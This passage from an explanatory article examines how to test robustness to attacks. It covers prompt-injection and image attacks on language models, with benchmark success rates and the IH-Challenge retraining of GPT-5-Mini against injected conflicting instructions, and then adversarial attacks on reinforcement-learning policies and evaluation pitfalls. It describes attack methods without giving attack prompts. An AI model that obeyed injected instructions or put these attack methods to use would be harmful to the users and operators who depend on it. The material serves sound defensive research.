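Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for their tasks, but they write that developers train models against known attacks. Comparing levels of reasoning within one model keeps that earlier training fixed, so it can't show whether reasoning would help as much without that training.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three models that read both images and text and had previously received no, some or extensive adversarial training on images. An attacker altered an image to make each model write a chosen sentence. The researchers measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the sentence is less probable, and tested whether a written instruction to ignore text in the image raised this loss.

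After 300 attack steps, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the extensively trained model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the model with some training. The attack still succeeded on the untrained model despite the instruction. A separate reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.

This may explain an exception in the OpenAI study. Altered images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the most reasoning tested lowered that only to 39%. If McDonald and colleagues' explanation is right, written attacks may be easier to reason about because they are more like ordinary training text.

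### Why released models can't settle the question

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 then did better, with attacks succeeding 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No browser attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

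Such results can't be credited to routine training, because developers usually train released models on some attacks. Public tests can give them more attacks to train on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan, Meta and other organisations, describes a competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The organisers gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, so a later model that resists similar attacks may have been trained on them.

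The results also depend on other safeguards and on the setting. Anthropic found that adding safety instructions to every conversation on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

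Outside tests of released models have the same limitation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful aims, but comparing such models can't isolate the effect of any one part of their training.

### The same model before and after training on attacks

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating that effect in *IH-Challenge*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow trusted instructions when less trusted text contradicts them. A second language model wrote the conflicting text, tested it on GPT-5-Mini as training progressed, and revised it based on the results. A program then graded the responses, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that obeyed the trusted instruction.

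Human attackers who could adapt their prompts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained model, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained one. The retrained model also resisted kinds of attack held out from training. On an internal set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%. It became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

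The comparison still lacks a control. The original GPT-5-Mini's training probably already included some attacks, and the retraining also added more examples of conflicting instructions. A third version, trained on the same conflicts without an attacker searching for difficult wording, would show how much the attacks contributed.

Guo and colleagues also froze the retrained model and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily during training.

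## How should a claim of robustness to unseen attacks be tested?

To test such a claim, researchers have to keep attack results out of every choice that shapes the policy, then attack the finished policy as hard as they can. Both are easy to get wrong. Some researchers set a penalty's strength after looking at attacked returns, and some report high attacked returns that a stronger attacker would have cut to almost nothing. A sound test goes in this order:

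1. State the threat model and the budget, which is how much the attacker may change.
2. Train policies in routine conditions, with several penalty strengths and random seeds.
3. Choose the penalty strength from routine returns alone.
4. Freeze the policy, and fix whether it will act randomly or always take its most likely action.
5. Train new attackers against each frozen policy, with several methods and seeds.
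6. Attack control policies in the same way.
7. Report the routine return next to the lowest return that any attacker achieved.

Researchers should set the attack budget, ε, before testing, because someone who tries ten budgets can report only the one where the new method has its biggest lead. They should also state ε relative to the range of each sensor reading, since 0.1 is tiny for a reading that spans 100 units but large for one that spans 0.2. It helps to include one budget too large for any policy to withstand, because if the return stays high at that budget, the attack isn't working.

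### How tuning lets the attack back in

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, Li and colleagues trained policies without an attacker, but they considered performance under attack on the four-against-three StarCraft map when choosing the penalty weight λ. They then tested on that map with the same kind of attack, so the threat wasn't entirely unseen.

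They list the same λ for all the StarCraft maps with MADDPG, so the leak is smaller on the other five maps. For StarCraft with QMIX and for the gathering robots, they give the values but not how they chose them. They say only that λ worked best between 5×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁴, not whether "best" refers to performance under attack.

Using attack results to pick one of eight values for a setting gives the policy at most three bits of information about the attack, too little to teach an agent how to respond to a traitor. But the choice still inflates the score. If all eight settings are equally robust and each measured return has a standard error of 10, the best of the eight will look about 14 points better than it is, on average. Retraining with new seeds after the choice removes this bias, though the setting remains tuned to that attack.

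Ashlag and colleagues chose the largest entropy coefficient that lowered routine performance by less than 5%, a rule that requires no attack results. The table compares the two approaches using invented numbers. The designer tunes on attack A and never sees attack B.

| Penalty strength | Routine return | Return under attack A | Return under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 35 | 41 |
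| 0.03 | 97 | 52 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 60 | 38 |

The 5% rule picks a penalty of 0.03, because 0.1 lowers the routine return by 7%. A designer who looks at the results under attack A picks 0.1, whether they judge by the attacked return alone or by its sum with the routine return. The designer could then report a return of 66, but only 52 would be a fair figure for an unseen attack. Against attack B, the tuned policy does worse than the one chosen by the 5% rule. With other numbers, the stronger penalty could have done better against both attacks, but finding that out would require running attack B.

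The leak may not have affected the MIR3 experiment. Routine performance collapsed at every λ above the one Li and colleagues chose, so the 5% rule would probably have picked the same value.

One weakness of the 5% rule is that a percentage loss, like MIR3's percentage gain on the real robots, depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RobustRLlib* by measuring the loss on a scale from a fixed low score to a fixed high one.

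The rule also assumes that a stronger penalty protects better as long as it barely lowers routine return. This was true of the state entropy bonus on the puck-pushing task, but not of the entropy bonus on Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues' wave-pattern system. Checking routine return also can't catch every bad setting, such as estimating state entropy from too few runs.

A designer who tunes on one kind of attack can still make a fair claim of robustness to unseen attacks by keeping a different kind for the final test. The claim then covers attacks unlike the one used for tuning.

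### Learning the worst attack

Many attacks on observations work one step at a time. They look for the small change that moves the action furthest, or that most lowers the estimated return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers that plan ahead instead. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and shows the policy a false state ŝ within the budget. It then receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Since the policy is frozen, the next state follows the probabilities

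p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ)·p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over actions. As in Gleave and colleagues' games, the attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the best policy for it is the worst possible attack.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this result to attacks on the true state, the actions and the rewards. It also shows that finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, but standard methods can find the best attack efficiently.

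Planning matters because a policy can be weak even without any neural network error. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact policy for a small grid world with traps, then let an attacker report a neighbouring square instead of the agent's true one. The attacker repeatedly steered the agent into a trap. A policy that remembered earlier observations, using only eight memory states, avoided nearly all the harm. An attack that only looks for inputs where a network's output changes sharply would miss this kind of weakness.

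### Defences that held, then fell

The choice of attacker can greatly affect the result of a robustness test. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, an ordinary PPO policy scored 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 under random noise. Under Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, it scored −660 because the robot ran backwards.

Liang and colleagues later compared several defences under another attack, PA-AD. PA-AD learns which way to push the policy's action, then uses the policy's gradients to find an observation that has that effect. Among the defences, SA-PPO adds a smoothness penalty based on worst-case observations. ATLA-PPO combines such a penalty with training against a learned attacker, and PA-ATLA-PPO trains against PA-AD itself. The table gives average returns for the four-legged Ant.

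| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

ATLA-PPO kept 70% of its return against an attacker trained specifically to beat it, but only 4% against PA-AD. Testing with only the attacks in the first three columns would therefore have made it look highly robust. One likely reason for the difference is that Ant's observation has 111 numbers but its action has only eight, so searching for ways to push the action is much easier than searching over observations.

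But PA-AD isn't always the strongest attack. On Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the other learned attacker. The PA-ATLA-PPO policy had trained against PA-AD, which may have made that attack look weaker than it would against another policy. A test therefore needs several attacks and should report the lowest result.

The same thing happened on Atari. In Bank Heist, with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, a smoothed deep Q-network scored 1,245 without an attack, 1,176 under a ten-step gradient attack and 489 under PA-AD. Liang and colleagues found that 50 gradient steps did no more damage to the defended policies than ten, so an attack can stop improving with more steps even when a much stronger attack exists. SortRL's uncertified scores at 5/255 came from the same kind of gradient attack, so they may also overstate its robustness.

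### Three ways an attacker can be too weak

Randomness in a policy can hide its gradients. The encoder in robust predictable control, for example, adds random noise to each representation, so a direction that does harm for one draw of the noise may do none for the next. If the random part of the gradient is ten times as large as the useful part, averaging 100 draws makes the two equal, and averaging 10,000 cuts the random part to a tenth of the useful part. Testers can check the gradient attack by also running an attacker that learns only from rewards. If that attacker does more damage, the gradient attack was too weak.

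Another common fault is training the attacker too little. Testers can avoid this by plotting the policy's return under attack against the attacker's training time, and training the attacker until the curve is flat. The success rate of Guo and colleagues' attacker against GPT-5-Mini, by contrast, kept rising during training.

A flat curve may still mean that the attacker got stuck, so testers also need to vary its settings. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each policy, with varied learning rates and other settings, and reported the lowest return. When the policy had a memory, they gave the attacker one too. Li and colleagues averaged over one attacker per soldier, which suits their objective, but a few attackers that failed to learn would make MIR3 look better than it is.

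Taking the lowest of many results has a smaller bias in the other direction. Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. If each attacker runs for 50 episodes, the lowest average return will be about 180 below the true value by chance. Rerunning the attacker that produced it on new episodes corrects this.

The policies also vary, and using more attackers doesn't make up for testing too few policies. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness, although they ranked the policies using weaker attacks, before training the learned attackers.

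Finally, an attack is often weaker when it is computed against a different network. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to imitate each policy, found the observations that most changed the imitator's actions, and showed those to the real policy. On Ant, the ordinary policy earned a reward of 3,668 under this attack, compared with 1,759 when they computed the same attack on the policy itself. On HalfCheetah, the transferred attack was slightly stronger. Surviving only transferred attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

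The test should also attack the complete system that will be in use. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) describes a defence that detects suspicious observations and cleans them up. Its designers retested it with attackers that knew about both parts. In the worst case, an Ant policy's performance fell by 28%. Some other policies earned more reward under the adapted attacks, because fooling the detector and the policy together is harder. The test should therefore include both the original and the adapted attacks.

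### Robust or merely insensitive?

A policy can resist an attack on its observations by barely using them, and a test that reports only the share of return kept would favor such a policy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO kept 83% of its return under attack, falling from 3,632 to 3,028. ATLA-PPO kept only 78%, falling from 6,157 to 4,806, but its return was far higher both with and without the attack. Under the PA-AD attack, the two had nearly equal returns of 2,512 and 2,576. ATLA-PPO's advantage there was almost entirely in its return without an attack, which is clear only when returns with and without the attack are both reported.

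The most useful control is a policy that ignores its input, such as the best fixed sequence of actions, because false observations cannot affect it. Suppose its return is 30, while one regularised policy falls from 95 to 32 under attack and another falls from 40 to 36. The second keeps 90% of its return and the first only 34%, but under attack neither does much better than the control.

For a robot team, the matching control draws each action from the robot's average behaviour. This is the learned action prior that MIR3's penalty pulls the policy towards, so the comparison would show whether the rest of the policy still contributes anything under attack. A hijacked member can still disrupt the control team by blocking the way or staying away from the meeting point.

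An ordinary policy with added noise is a good control for testing an entropy bonus. The tester freezes a policy trained without the bonus and adds noise until its actions are as random as those of the policy trained with it. If the noisy policy withstands the attack equally well, randomness explains the protection and training with the bonus added nothing. Eysenbach and Levine ran a similar control in their test with an L-shaped obstacle, where added noise was a poor substitute for the bonus.

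The ordinary policy also needs its own tuning. Li, Mao and colleagues found that better training settings alone can make policies more robust, so a regularised policy with carefully chosen settings would probably beat an untuned ordinary one even if the penalty had no effect.

As another control, a penalty designed for hijacked teammates should also be tested against different kinds of threats, such as noisy sensors, weaker motors and altered dynamics. If it doesn't help against these, the claim of robustness has to be narrower. If it helps just as much against threats that its theory excludes, the theory probably doesn't explain the benefit, and the penalty may simply have made training more stable.

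### What recent benchmarks supply

Several benchmarks now provide various ready-made threats. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) can disturb a policy's observations, actions and rewards, as well as the environment's dynamics. It offers random disturbances and, for observations and actions, an attacker that picks harmful ones. *OmniPiano* (2026) tests policies that control simulated hands playing the piano, with set levels for each disturbance. It can alter what the policy observes of the hands and keys, but not the fingering instructions that specify what to play. It can also change gravity, friction and the hands' starting position, alone or together.

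RobustRLlib, from October 2026, is the broadest comparison of methods so far. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies and tested them all under the same disturbances. Their main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 conditions. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 under the strongest.

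The threat a method was designed for poorly predicted where it did best. A version of ATLA-PPO, designed for altered observations, did best against both altered observations and altered actions. Soft actor-critic with domain randomisation, designed for altered dynamics, also coped best with delays in carrying out actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several disturbances, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

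A high return can also hide damage. On a drawer-opening task, two policies both scored 99.6%, but one stayed within the robot's joint limits in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

RobustRLlib has two gaps for testing these methods. First, it treats soft actor-critic, which has an entropy bonus, as a standard algorithm, and it includes neither an information penalty nor a KL penalty towards an action prior as a defence. Second, its adversarial mode searches for a harmful change separately at each step, so it can miss an attack that does its damage several steps later. A developer could use its shared set of disturbances to test a regularised policy against different kinds of threat, but would still have to train new attackers against the frozen policy to estimate the worst case.
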